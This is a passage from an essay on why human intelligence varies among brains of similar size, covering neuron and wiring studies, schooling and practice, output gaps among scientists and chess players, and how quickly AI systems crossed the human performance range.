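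Debatin agrees that energy matters but thinks Geary focuses on too small a part of the system. Efficient mitochondria don't help if glucose and oxygen don't reach them fast enough. Proteins carry glucose from the blood into the brain, and among people with a rare defect in one of them, those with more impaired transport tend to have more severe intellectual disability. Cells also make some ATP outside the mitochondria by glycolysis, which yields only two molecules of ATP per glucose but may matter when demand rises suddenly. Debatin therefore proposes looking at the most ATP the whole brain can produce when demand is high.

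On this view, two people can reach the same capacity in different ways, just as one high jumper can clear a bar through long training and another through height. A weakness in one part of the system may hardly matter if other parts make up for it. This would explain why severe mitochondrial disease harms thinking while ordinary differences in mitochondria might have little effect. Debatin points out that this also weakens Geary's evidence from patients.

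Debatin reports that extra glucose or oxygen often improves mental performance in experiments, but not consistently. The benefits seem larger on demanding tasks, and extra glucose seems to help most in people whose bodies regulate it poorly. This suggests that energy supply sometimes limits some people's thinking, but it is weak evidence that most healthy people would reason much better with a larger supply.

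### Measurements that could decide between the views

Debatin suggests measuring peak ATP production with brain scans while people work on several unfamiliar tasks, each adjusted to be very hard for the person doing it. Adjusting the difficulty avoids the main problem with the early studies of neural efficiency, in which able people's brains may have used less energy because those people found the tasks easy.

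The measurement would be difficult because thinking adds only 5%, and PET measurements of oxygen use vary by about that much when the same person is scanned again. Researchers would probably have to measure the increase in particular areas, using absolute rates, and scan each person several times. They would also need more than a glucose scan, because cells trap the tracer at an early step, before most of the ATP is made. Magnetic resonance spectroscopy, which detects chemicals by their magnetic signals, can follow some of the later steps.

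A simpler study would compare the brain's total energy use with IQ. If brain size were the only link between the two, their correlation would be about 0.25 × 10/17, or 0.15. The study would need about 350 people to have an 80% chance of detecting it, and more if each person had only one scan. Under both the organization and tissue views, the correlation should nearly disappear after adjusting for brain size. If energy supply limits thought, people whose brains use more energy per gram should still score higher. Testing Geary's theory would also require measuring how much ATP each brain makes from the oxygen it uses.

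A positive result would not show whether greater energy use causes greater ability. A brain with more synapses might reason better and also use more energy to run them. A randomized trial could help answer this. It would give healthy adults either a supplement that increases their ATP supply or a placebo, then compare their scores on hard, unfamiliar problems. Creatine, one of the supplements that Debatin lists as improving cognitive performance, is cheap and easy to take, so a trial could include thousands of people.

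## What differs between brains of similar size

Brain volume and power use explain so little of the difference in ability that most of it must come from something else. So far, "organization" has been little more than a name for whatever that is. If it is a real property of brains, researchers should be able to find it in the tissue, and they have looked in single neurons, in the fibres between regions and in the pattern of the whole network.

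### Neurons from surgical patients

Researchers can seldom test living human neurons, because nobody removes healthy brain tissue just to study it. But surgeons sometimes have to cut through healthy cortex to reach a tumour or the source of epileptic seizures. For *Large and fast human pyramidal neurons associate with intelligence* (2018), Goriounova, Heyer and colleagues collected such tissue from the temporal lobes of 46 patients who had taken a full IQ test, typically within a week of surgery.

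A neuron receives most of its signals through branching fibres called dendrites. In 25 patients, the total length of a neuron's dendrites correlated with IQ at 0.51, and the number of branch points at 0.46.

The team also measured spikes, the brief jumps in voltage that neurons use to send signals. When a neuron fires repeatedly, the voltage rises more slowly in later spikes. At 20 to 40 spikes per second, it rose at 84% of its speed in the first spike in neurons from patients with IQs above 100, compared with 74% in those from patients with lower IQs. Across 31 patients, the speed of the rise during repeated firing had a correlation of 0.46 with IQ.

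Larger neurons may be faster, because larger dendrites draw away more current as a spike begins, which makes the voltage change more quickly. A neuron whose spikes rise faster can time them to match faster changes in its input. In computer models of 72 of the patients' neurons, the largest could follow inputs that fluctuated 400 to 500 times a second, while smaller ones could follow only about 200. A brain with larger neurons could therefore pass on more of the information it receives.

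The correlations are much less certain than the mechanism. The dendrite measurements typically included two neurons per patient, out of about 16 billion in the cortex. With only 25 patients, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.14 to 0.75. The first MRI study of brain volume was also small and reported the same correlation, 0.51, but larger studies have since found about half that.

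Severe illness could also have affected both the patients' neurons and their IQ scores. Their average IQ was 90, and 41 of the 46 took epilepsy drugs. Goriounova and colleagues found no link between the cell measurements and the length of the illness or the frequency of seizures, but they could easily have missed one in such a small sample. The highest IQ was 125, so the study is also of little use for understanding people as able as the mathematician.

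Patients with longer dendrites also had a thicker temporal cortex (*r* = 0.50). Some of the extra brain volume seen in scans may therefore come from larger neurons, in which case the tissue and organization views would be descriptions of the same cells.

Comparisons between species also suggest that neuron quality matters. According to *Genes, Cells and Brain Areas of Intelligence*, these neurons have dendrites three times as large in humans as in mice or macaques, and human synapses transfer information at up to nine times the rate of mouse synapses. But mice and humans differ in so many other ways that the comparison can't show how much dendrite size and synaptic transfer rate contribute to intelligence.

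### Dendrites on brain scans

Researchers can study many more people with a scanner, though far less directly. Diffusion MRI tracks the movement of water in the brain. Water moves easily along a fibre but not through its wall, so researchers can use its movement to estimate how densely fibres are packed and how many directions they run in.

Genç, Fraenz and colleagues (2018), in *Diffusion markers of dendritic density and arborization in gray matter*, scanned 259 healthy adults and repeated the analysis with data from 498 others. People who did better on a pattern-reasoning test tended to have slightly less densely packed fibres in the cortex (*r* = −0.13 in the first group and −0.10 in the second). Their fibres also tended to run in fewer directions (*r* = −0.21 and −0.15), which the researchers interpret as less branching. The researchers suggest that sparser circuits process information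 more directly and so need less activity. This would fit the finding that more able people sometimes show lower brain activation.

This seems to contradict the surgical study, in which more branching went with higher IQ. The density result is easy to reconcile, because larger neurons sit further apart. The branching result is harder to reconcile, but the two studies may have measured different things. A typical scan averages over cubes about 2 millimetres across, each containing roughly 200,000 neurons in the cortex. Fibres that run in many directions don't necessarily have many branches. Someone could test this by giving surgical patients a diffusion scan and then counting the branches in the removed tissue.

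None of the scan correlations was clearly stronger than the one for cortex volume, which was 0.20 in the first group and 0.19 in the second.

### White matter

Most of the long fibres in white matter have a fatty coating, myelin, that speeds up their signals. Well-coated, well-aligned fibres could help distant regions work together. In Hidese, Ota and colleagues' *Correlation Between the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale-3rd Edition Metrics and Brain Structure* (2020), 266 healthy adults took a full IQ test and had diffusion scans. A standard measure of fibre quality correlated with how quickly people did simple tasks, but not significantly with overall IQ. A study of this size would fail to detect a true correlation of 0.1 more often than not.

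The largest study of this kind did find a link with *g*. Buchanan, Moodie and colleagues (2026), in *General cognitive function and the brain’s structural connectome*, mapped 818 connections between 85 regions in 38,824 people. They used part of the sample to measure how strongly each connection was related to *g*, then combined the connections into a score for each of 18,642 other participants. The score correlated with *g* at 0.26 when based on the estimated number of fibre paths between regions, and at 0.13 to 0.18 when based on two measures of fibre quality.

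The number of fibre paths largely reflects brain size, since it correlated with total brain volume at 0.80. When Buchanan and colleagues adjusted for the size of each region, the average association between the number of paths and *g* fell from 0.10 to 0.03. They suggest that larger brains may do better partly because they have more long-range connections. These connections would then help explain the advantage of size, but would not be a separate cause of ability.

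The measures of white matter quality hardly depend on brain size, so they are better evidence that organization matters. But a correlation of 0.18 corresponds to only about 3% of the variance. The correlation also grew stronger with age, so part of it probably reflects how well people's white matter has lasted rather than how well it worked when they were young.

### Frontal and parietal regions

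In 2007, Rex Jung and Richard Haier reviewed 37 brain-imaging studies and proposed the parieto-frontal integration theory. In this theory, parietal regions towards the back of the brain combine information from the senses, frontal regions test possible solutions, and people reason better when these regions communicate well.

Later research partly supports this. *Decoding the human brain during intelligence testing* found no significant association between the total connectedness of brain regions and intelligence. In four frontal and parietal regions, however, connections to a wider range of brain networks were associated with higher intelligence.

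But the theory seems to include too few regions. In Buchanan and colleagues' maps, the connections of 73 to 85% of regions, depending on the measure, were significantly associated with *g*. These regions were in every lobe and in structures deep below the cortex. Frontal and parietal regions were among the most important, but no small circuit accounted for *g*.

### The whole network

The neuroscientist Aron Barbey therefore looks for the basis of *g* in the whole network. Strong connections let the brain move easily between familiar states, which should help people use what they already know (crystallized intelligence). Weak connections, many of them long, make unfamiliar states easier to reach, which should help with new problems (fluid intelligence). In an early test, described in *Study* (University of Illinois, 2022), his team gave 297 students a range of mental tests and scanned their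 brains at rest.

Barbey's group reported further support in *The network architecture of general intelligence* (2026), which found that *g* involves many networks, relies on weak, long-range connections and depends on a "small-world" design, in which a few long shortcuts link tight local clusters.

Other researchers have failed to confirm some of this. *Global brain efficiency fails to predict general intelligence in large study* (Petrova, 2026) describes work in which small-world design and other measures of the whole network did not predict ability, while the connection patterns of individual regions did. Both results could be right if a small-world design is necessary for intelligence but nearly the same in everyone.

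Ng, Feusner and Hawco (2026), in *Structural and dynamic functional controllability*, tested Barbey's explanation of the two kinds of intelligence in about 945 young adults. They calculated how well each brain region could push the network into easy-to-reach or hard-to-reach states. The first measure should have been better at predicting vocabulary and the second at predicting reasoning, but each predicted both about equally well. Neither did significantly better than simply adding up the strength of a region's connections. (The theory describes states by the "energy" needed to reach them, but this is a quantity in a mathematical model and has nothing to do with watts.)

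Ng and colleagues found that changing patterns of brain activity predicted about 12 percentage points more of the variance in *g* than the layout of the fibres did. This may mean that how a brain uses its connections matters more than which connections it has, or only that scanners measure activity better than they measure fibres.

### Predicting intelligence from a scan

If each feature contributes a little, combining them should predict intelligence better than any one alone. The test has to use new people, because an algorithm with thousands of brain measurements can always find some combination that fits a few hundred volunteers. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* cites earlier claims that brain measures predicted 40% of the variance in intelligence among 296 young adults and 20% in a group of 884, and states that both need replicating.

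*Exploring the link between body physiology and cognition* (Buianova and Pat, 2026) predicted 23% of the variance in *g* from brain measurements, the highest figure from a large recent study. It trained algorithms on 81 sets of measurements from more than 30,000 UK Biobank participants and tested them only on people left out of the training. The predictions correlated with *g* at 0.48. A similar UK Biobank study, *Multimodal MRI marker of cognition*, predicted 16% of the variance. The two studies differ most on diffusion scans, which alone predicted 17% in the first and 7% in the second, so the result seems to depend heavily on how researchers process the scans and whom they include.

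Even 23% overstates how much the scans reveal about differences in ability between people of the same age. UK Biobank's volunteers are middle-aged or older, and both brains and test scores decline with age. Age correlated with *g* at −0.40 and with the brain-based predictions at −0.58. The correlation between predictions and *g* among people of the same age should therefore be about:

(0.48 − 0.40 × 0.58) / √((1 − 0.40²)(1 − 0.58²)) ≈ 0.33

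A correlation of 0.33 means the predictions explain about 11% of the variance in intelligence. Some of that must come from size, since total grey matter volume was one of the features most closely related to the predictions. If size contributes its usual 6%, only about 5% is left for everything else the scans detect.

Measurements of the body predicted 16% of the variance in intelligence without any brain scan. Fat in the thigh muscles, lung capacity and blood pressure were among the most useful measurements. Buianova and Pat found that brain measures shared 85% of this predictive power, so a brain scan partly detects general health.

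About 77% of the variance in *g* therefore remains unexplained, or 89% among people of the same age. Two people of the same age with the same predicted *g* would differ by about 16 IQ points on average, compared with 17 for two random people of that age.

Some of the unexplained variance is error in the tests. *Re-visiting cognitive reserve* compares its predictions with a "noise ceiling", the most variance any prediction could explain given the test's reliability. The best scans capture 23% of the total variance, which would be 29% of the explainable variance if the ceiling were 80%.

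Better scans might also help. *Relationship between cognitive abilities and mental health* reports that scans taken during a memory task predict ability relatively well, although the task is itself partly another test of ability. *Structural-functional brain network coupling during cognitive demand reveals intelligence-relevant communication strategies* compared the brain's fibres with its activity during tasks, but predicted only 7% of the variance in intelligence.

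Organization could still be important despite the poor predictions. The wiring maps reduce something like 100 trillion connections to 818, and the features that matter could be too small for any scanner to detect. But the organizational features found so far explain only a small part of the differences in intelligence, and the belief that organization explains most of the rest is still an inference.

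### A year of schooling

Learning is easier to study, because governments sometimes change how long children stay in school. *Students’ intelligence test results after six and sixteen months of irregular schooling* notes that average IQ rose when Norway extended compulsory schooling from seven years to nine.

A 2018 meta-analysis by Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob combined 142 estimates from 42 data sets with over 600,000 people. *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability* gives its main results for an additional year of education:

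- 5.23 IQ points for starting school a year earlier
- 2.06 points for an extra year of basic schooling
- 1.20 points for an extra year of higher education

The first two estimates use natural experiments. Children born just before a cut-off date start school a year earlier than children born just after it, though they are almost the same age. A change in the law affects able and less able pupils alike.

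The estimate for higher education is weaker, because able people are more likely to go to university. Researchers adjust for scores on an earlier test, but those scores contain errors. Suppose two 11-year-olds both score 110, but one is really at about 105 and had a good day, while the other is really at 115 and had a bad day. The second child is more likely to go to university and will probably score higher as an adult, even if university adds nothing. Researchers who compare people with equal early scores would then attribute to university a difference that already existed.

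A genetic method gives a similar overall figure. *Education, intelligence and Alzheimer’s disease* estimates that each extra year of education raises intelligence by 0.16 SD, or 2.4 IQ points, and that higher intelligence also leads people to stay in education longer.

Schooling may improve particular skills rather than *g*. Ritchie, Bates and Deary (2015), in *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability*, studied 1,091 people who had taken an intelligence test at 11 and took ten more tests at about 70. Those with more education did better than their childhood scores predicted, but the pattern across the ten tests fitted gains in particular skills better than a rise in *g*. *Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span* suggests that school could produce such gains by teaching facts, strategies and how to take tests, and that practice in reasoning might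 change the brain.

If the mathematician had eight more years of higher education than her reader, the estimate of 1.20 points per year would put her only about 10 IQ points ahead, and nobody has shown that the gains keep adding up over that many years. But IQ is a poor measure of what she learned, because the tests mostly avoid material that only some people have studied. A year of topology may hardly change her score even though it lets her solve problems she couldn't have understood before.

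### What practice changes in experts

In 1980, K. Anders Ericsson, William Chase and Steve Faloon described a student who practised repeating lists of random digits. He began with an ordinary memory span of about seven digits. After about 230 hours of practice over a year and a half, he could repeat about 79. He was a keen runner and had learned to group digits into running times. For example, he remembered 3492 as 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, close to a world record for the mile.

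His performance rose elevenfold while his brain presumably used about as much power as before. But when the researchers gave him letters instead of digits, his span fell back to about six. He had learned a method for remembering digits and had not improved his memory in general.

Chess players show the same pattern. In 1973, William Chase and Herbert Simon gave players five seconds to look at a position from a real game. A master could put about 16 pieces back in the right places, and a beginner about four. When the pieces were placed at random, the master's advantage almost disappeared. Masters have learned thousands of common patterns, and random positions contain few of them.

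Practice alone doesn't make people equally skilled, however. In a 2014 meta-analysis, Brooke Macnamara, David Hambrick and Frederick Oswald found that the amount of deliberate practice accounted for 26% of the variance in performance at games, 21% in music and only 4% in education. These figures are based on correlations, and people who make fast progress may choose to practise more.

Practice can also change brain tissue in ways that show up on a scan. Katherine Woollett and Eleanor Maguire followed 79 people training to be London taxi drivers, who have to memorize the city's streets. Grey matter increased in the back of the hippocampus, a region important for memory, in the trainees who qualified but not in those who failed.

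### Components, wiring and learned methods

These findings seem to describe three ways in which one brain can be better than another of the same size. It can have better components, better wiring or better learned methods. Most of the findings fit more than one:

| Finding | Most natural explanation | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Longer dendrites and faster spikes | Components | Learning, since dendrites can grow with use |
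| Higher-quality white matter | Components | Wiring, or healthier ageing |
| More fibre paths between regions | More tissue | Wiring |
| More varied long-range connections | Wiring | Learning |
| Gains from schooling and practice | Learned methods | Small changes in wiring |

The distinction matters because only wiring and learned methods resemble a better algorithm. A neuron that keeps its spikes sharp resembles a faster chip, which runs the same program in less time. Equal power doesn't mean equal hardware, since two computers can each draw 20 W even if one has much better chips. If most differences in human ability came from the quality of neurons, we could learn little from them about what a better algorithm could achieve.

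One way to tell these kinds of difference apart is to see how many tasks an advantage helps with. Better neurons should help with almost everything, while a learned method should help mainly with the tasks it fits, as the digit method did. Scores on all mental tests correlate positively, which suggests that people differ in something more general than specific methods. But differences in general wiring could produce the same pattern as better neurons, and some learned skills, such as reading, are useful in nearly every subject.

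Speed also seems unlikely to explain the whole gap between the mathematician and her reader. If slower neurons were the only difference, he should be able to follow her proof by spending longer on each line. But he would need several years of study, and by then he would have learned her methods.

He might still never catch up, because the kinds of difference can reinforce each other. Small advantages in components or wiring could make learning faster, and faster learning could encourage more study. After twenty years, most of the visible gap between the two people would be in what they know, even if it began with a slight difference in their neurons.

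Separating the effects of neurons, wiring and training would require measuring all three in the same people, preferably from childhood. No study has come close to doing this, so nobody knows how much of the difference in intelligence each one explains. Training is the only one of the three that experiments have shown to produce large gains while the brain stays nearly the same, and the largest gains are limited to the skill practised.

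## How large the ability gaps are when measured by output

IQ scores only rank people, so they can't show how much more the mathematician can work out than her reader. For that we need measures that are meaningful in themselves, such as papers published, hours needed to finish a program, or games won.

Even measures of output can mislead. In one year's Putnam competition, a very hard mathematics contest for university students, a third of the entrants scored 0 and someone scored 100, according to AI Impacts. These scores can't show how many times better the top student was than those who scored 0. On an easier exam, nearly everyone would have earned some marks, and the same students would have looked much closer in ability.

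### Scientists

*On the Statistics of Individual Variations of Productivity in Research Laboratories* (Shockley, 1957) reports that some researchers published at least fifty times as fast as others. People differ far less in simpler tasks, such as running a mile. William Shockley, a physicist who shared a Nobel Prize for the transistor, later became notorious for promoting eugenics.

The logarithm of the publication rate roughly followed a bell curve, so each equal step up the curve multiplies output by the same factor. If a researcher one SD above the median publishes twice as much as the median researcher, a researcher two SDs above publishes four times as much.

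Shockley suggested that this happens because a paper has to clear a series of hurdles. *William Shockley on what makes a person who publishes a lot of papers* lists eight of them: finding a good problem, working on it, recognizing a worthwhile result, knowing when to stop, writing well enough, learning from criticism, submitting the paper and persisting with revisions. If the chances of clearing them multiply, then:

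- someone 10% better at every step publishes 1.1⁸ ≈ 2.1 times as much
- someone 50% better publishes 1.5⁸ ≈ 26 times as much
- a fiftyfold gap takes an advantage of only 63% at each step, since 1.63⁸ ≈ 50

This supports the view that modest mental differences can have large effects. But clearing at least two of the eight hurdles depends more on determination than on intelligence, and one person has to be better at all eight to get the full effect.

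Shockley thought the pattern pointed to some fairly basic mental attribute. Readers of the post on his model raised another possibility, the Matthew effect, in which early success attracts money and collaborators, which bring more success. If two equally able researchers start with the same output and one's grows 10% a year faster, after 20 years she will be publishing 6.7 times as much per year. The head of a large laboratory may also share the credit for papers that other people mostly wrote. A fifty-to-one gap in publications is believable, but the gap in what the researchers could work out alone is probably much smaller.

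### Workers and programmers

Hunter, Schmidt and Judiesch (1990), in *Individual differences in output variability as a function of job complexity*, compared workers within the same job. They adjusted for measurement error and for the narrowing that happens because employers don't hire at random. The more information a job required people to process, the more their output varied:

| Complexity of the job | SD of output, as % of the mean | Output of a worker one SD above average, relative to one SD below |
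|---|---|---|
| Low | 19% | 1.5 times |
| Medium | 32% | 1.9 times |
| High | 48% | 2.8 times |

Sales jobs, which the table leaves out, varied considerably more.

A factor of 2.8 is far smaller than fifty, partly because it compares fairly ordinary workers rather than the extremes. The shape of the distribution also matters. If output in complex jobs followed a bell curve with an SD of 48%, people 2.1 SDs below average would produce nothing and anyone lower would produce less than nothing, so the curve can't hold at the bottom. It may not hold at the top either. Aguinis (2015) studied why some work has a larger share of "productivity stars", people whose output is far above everyone else's.

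Some of the spread in output may also come from differences in effort. Schmidt and Hunter reported in 1983 that output varied less among workers paid by the piece than among those paid by the hour. Judiesch and Schmidt re-examined that conclusion in *Between-Worker Variability in Output under Piece-Rate versus Hourly Pay Systems* (2000). If the way people are paid changes the spread, ability can't explain all of it.

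The best-known claim about programmers is that the best are ten times as productive as the worst. It goes back to an experiment that Harold Sackman and colleagues published in 1968, in which the slowest of a dozen experienced programmers took 28 times as long as the fastest to debug a program. But some of the programmers worked directly at a terminal while others waited for printouts, and they didn't all use the same programming language. In 1999, the computer scientist Lutz Prechelt called the 28-to-1 figure incorrect and misleading. Steve McConnell, who writes about software development, replied to such criticism that the gap in the data was still more than tenfold after allowing for the flaws.

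Even if McConnell is right, comparing the best with the worst exaggerates how much programmers usually differ. In a group of 12, the best and worst are typically about 3.3 SDs apart, while two people picked at random differ by about 1.1 SDs. If output follows the same kind of curve as Shockley's, a tenfold gap between the best and worst of 12 means two random programmers typically differ by a factor of only about 2.2. With the same spread, the best and worst of a thousand would differ by a factor of nearly 100.

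### A chess rating converted into computation

Chess offers a better measure, because players compete under the same rules and the result is clear. Their Elo ratings predict scores: if one player's rating is *d* points higher than the other's, that player's expected share of the points is

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

A chess player rated 60 Elo points above an opponent has an expected score of about 58.5%, and a player rated 400 points above has an expected score of 91%. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) puts beginners at about 800, average players at 1,500 and professionals at 2,200. Magnus Carlsen reached the highest rating of any player, 2,882.

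Elo ratings are still relative to other players, but chess programs let us convert them into something physical. If a program gets twice as long to think and nothing else about it changes, it examines more positions and plays better. The usual rule of thumb among chess programmers is that this adds 50 to 70 points. Taking 60:

- the range from 800 to 2,800 is 2,000 points
- 2,000 ÷ 60 ≈ 33 doublings
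- 2³³ ≈ 8.6 billion

A fixed program that played like a beginner would need nearly ten billion times the computation to play like a world champion. The brains of a human beginner and a human champion both run on about 20 W.

The answer depends heavily on the rule of thumb. The factor is about 400 million at 70 points per doubling and about a trillion at 50.

The rate also can't be constant across the whole range. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined about 200 million positions per second, or 36 billion in three minutes. One ten-billionth of that is fewer than four positions, but a player usually has around 30 legal moves, so a program limited to that number would hardly be searching. If looking once at each move is enough to play like a beginner, which is only a guess, the range covers about 30 doublings, or roughly a billionfold increase in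 positions examined.

Extra search helps less and less as a chess program gets stronger, since a strong program already finds the right move most of the time. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, which pitted old and new versions of the program Stockfish against each other, attributes 30 to 50% of recent progress in computer chess to computation and the rest to better programs. It warns that its results may hold for fast games but not for longer ones.

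Earlier progress in computer chess also took more than higher clock speeds. According to *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, the leading program of 1984 had a rating of 1,631 on a 4 MHz processor, and by 2005 a program on a 1,200 MHz processor had passed the best humans, a gain of roughly 1,200 points. Clock speed doubled about eight times over that period, which accounts for about 490 points at the usual rate. The rest must have come from better programs and chips that did more per clock cycle.

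### Why most of the chess gap is practice

The factor of ten billion is how much more searching a fixed program would have to do to make up for the champion's knowledge of patterns. The champion's brain doesn't do that much more calculation than the beginner's, because the patterns masters have learned let them look seriously at only a few moves.

Most of this knowledge comes from practice. Carlsen had a rating of about 2,000 as a boy and later reached 2,882. That gain is equivalent to nearly 15 doublings, or a factor of about 27,000, but his brain had almost finished growing before he made it and probably used no more power afterward.

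Better teachers, including AI programs, can also raise the top of the range without any change in human brains. Bilalic and Vaci (2024), in *Advancing the (Elite) Grandmasters*, analysed 2.8 million decisions by elite chess players and wrote that AI has arguably improved human performance. Carlsen called the program AlphaZero his hero.

Practice doesn't fully explain differences in chess skill. In 2007, Fernand Gobet and Guillermo Campitelli reported that one of the Argentine players they studied became a master after about 3,000 hours of practice, while another needed over 23,000. But a beginner and a champion differ mostly in how much they have practised.

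In the Slate Star Codex essay, Scott Alexander uses an analogy to suggest how similar brains can give such different results. A girl has a $5,000 gaming computer that her parents have locked so that it runs only Minecraft. She needs a calculator, so she builds one out of Minecraft blocks, and it manages a couple of operations per second. Perhaps our brains evolved for other purposes and we do something similar when we play chess. If so, a slightly better arrangement of blocks could be many times as fast on the same computer.

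### The "village idiot" and Einstein

Yudkowsky's best-known chart, from his 2008 essay *My Childhood Role Model*, seems to show that the range of human intelligence is narrow. He draws a line with a mouse, a chimpanzee, the "village idiot" and Einstein all near the left end. The last two are almost touching, and the line continues far to the right.

Yudkowsky meant the distances on his chart to represent differences in brain design. Einstein and the village idiot both had a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and perhaps differed by a few "engine tweaks". He also meant the chart to warn against treating Einstein as the upper limit of intelligence. When he showed it at a conference in 2006, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter objected that Einstein should be far to the right.

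The chart has no units, so both could be right. One reader of the essay pointed out that the chart could show either how much design work a mind takes or how much that mind can accomplish. The human range could be narrow on the first scale and wide on the second. Yudkowsky accepted the distinction but doubted that the two scales would differ as much as his critics thought. He noted that a biased scale, such as the number of times someone has invented general relativity, can make any gap look enormous.

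He also thought society exaggerates the gap. If a virus killed enough of the cleverest people to lower the whole distribution by one standard deviation, the next generation would still have physicists. Some of them would otherwise have managed a McDonald's, but teachers would treat them as bright from an early age and train them accordingly.

The examples of scientists and chess players show that people's results vary widely. The eight hurdles illustrate how this can happen even when brain designs differ only slightly. But similar anatomy doesn't establish that the designs differ only slightly, because the wiring that matters may be too fine to see. Grace's fault argument also implies that two similar brains can perform very differently even when the better one is hard to improve.

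### Decades to cross the human range

AI Impacts replied to the chart with evidence from AI development. It first estimated that chess programs took about forty years to cross the human range and Go programs about twenty-five. If only a few tweaks separated a poor player from a champion, programs should have crossed that range quickly.

Later and more careful estimates were longer. AI Impacts found that chess programs took 49 years to go from a rating of about 800, in 1957, to a rating above the best human's, in 2006. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) gives an estimate of more than 30 years for Go. *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (AI Impacts, 2020) gives about 38 years for draughts. *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (AI Impacts, 2020) gives about 21 years for programs to get from beginner to high professional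 level at the video game.

The main exception is image recognition. AI Impacts (2020) found that programs took only three years to go from matching untrained people to matching trained ones on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. Most of the slow cases are games, and AI Impacts grants that general intelligence might behave differently.

How fast Go programs seem to have improved depends heavily on the starting date, because their progress looks slow when counted from the 1980s but very fast when counted from 2015. Alexander had once found the chart convincing partly because a Go program went from no wins against professionals to beating one of the best players in the world in about six months.

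Calendar years are also a poor measure of design effort, because computers kept improving while programmers worked. If hardware speed had doubled every two years from 1957 to 2006, the resulting 24 or so doublings would have added some 1,470 rating points at the usual rate, without any new ideas. So chess programmers may have spent part of those 49 years just waiting for faster machines.

### Yudkowsky's partial retraction

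In 2025, after someone called the chart completely wrong, Yudkowsky agreed that he had "underestimated this distance, at least partially out of youthful idealism". He later explained that he had been wrong about how long AI would take to go from seeming like a village idiot to seeming like Einstein. He did not withdraw the claim that there is a great deal of room above Einstein.

He also defended part of his record, saying that AI had arguably reached the village idiot's level only with GPT-4o or o1, two OpenAI models from 2024, and that the period in question was about five years, less than 7% of AI's 75-year history. He also said he had won the one clear bet his peers had offered him on the subject.

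That was probably his 2021 bet with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expected more gradual progress. According to Longterm Wiki, Yudkowsky put the probability that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025 above 16%. AI did reach it, but if his probability was not far above 16%, he didn't expect that to happen, so winning the bet shows only that he was less surprised than Christiano.

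Five years is very slow compared with Alexander's reading of the chart, which allowed for AI to reach an average person's level on January 1st and Einstein's on January 2nd. But it is about a tenth of the time that chess took.

Some of the chart's defenders think the delay is specific to language models, which learn mainly by imitating human text. The internet has plenty of text by ordinary people and very little by people like Einstein, so a model could reach the ordinary level quickly and then slow down, even if the two brain designs are close together. This is possible, but it excludes the only systems that could currently test the chart.

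### Mathematics and programming

In October 2021, OpenAI reported that its best system solved 55% of a set of school word problems, while a small group of children aged 9 to 12 solved 60%. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores at the Mathematical Olympiad.

Progress since then has been even faster. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level problems, some of which could take a specialist weeks. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) reports that the best AI score rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026, though the later score is on a corrected and slightly smaller set. AI therefore took about five years to go from a schoolchild's level to one that few mathematicians could match on such problems.

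AI has improved at a similar pace in programming contests. In 2022, DeepMind's AlphaCode did about as well as the median competitor on a popular contest site. In September 2025, an OpenAI system solved all 12 problems from the world finals for university teams, one more than the best human team.

For longer tasks, the research organization METR uses a measure that doesn't depend on ranks. It times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and finds the task length at which an AI system succeeds half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives 3.5 minutes for the 2023 model GPT-4. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) gives at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, more than 270 times as long. METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few tasks that long.

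These results don't place AI at a single point on Yudkowsky's line. The philosophy paper *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* questions whether such a line exists, and predicts that even very capable systems will sometimes fail at seemingly obvious tasks. Einstein also had to find his own problems, which a contest doesn't require. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results.

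On well-defined problems, however, AI has crossed most of the human range in about five years, far faster than it did in chess or Go. That makes the chart look more plausible than it did when AI Impacts criticized it. But developers also used much more computation each year, so we can't tell from the speed alone how much of the progress came from better design.

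## Whether AI systems on equal hardware differ as people do

AI developers routinely train two models on the same chips for the same number of hours, using different designs or different data, and see which does better. Nobody can do a similar experiment on people, because it would require giving two people identical brains and then changing how one of them is wired.

### Three kinds of equal hardware

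A language model consists mostly of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts text well. It handles text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Two models can be equal in:

- number of parameters, which is like comparing two brains with the same number of connections
- training compute, which for *N* parameters and *D* tokens of training text is about 6 × *N* × *D* FLOP, and is like comparing two people with similar brains at the same age
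- computation per answer, which is about 2 × *N* FLOP for each token if the model uses all its parameters, and is like giving two people the same time in an exam

Models trained with the same amount of computation can need very different amounts to run. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens takes 8.4 × 10²² FLOP, and so does training one with 7 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens. But the larger model needs ten times as much computation for every word it produces.

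Comparing people whose brains all use about 20 W is most like comparing AI systems that use the same amount of computation per answer. Most AI research instead holds the number of parameters or the training compute fixed.

### Ability per parameter

In *Densing Law of LLMs*, Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024) measured how much ability developers get from each parameter. They trained a series of small reference models and fitted curves that link a model's size to its test scores. They used these curves to estimate how many parameters a reference model would need to match any other model. A model's "capability density" is this estimate divided by its actual number of parameters. A 2-billion-parameter model that does as well as a 6-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 3.

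Across 29 open models, the highest density doubled about every 3.3 months, which is roughly a twelvefold increase per year. In February 2024, for example, a model with 2.4 billion parameters matched a 7-billion-parameter model released four months earlier.

But density can rise even when methods don't improve. The calculation assumes that the reference model learned from 1 trillion tokens, so a developer who trains a small model on far more text gets a higher density. Meta trained its 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on 2 trillion tokens and its 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on about 15 trillion. The newer model is only slightly larger, but its training used more than eight times as much compute.

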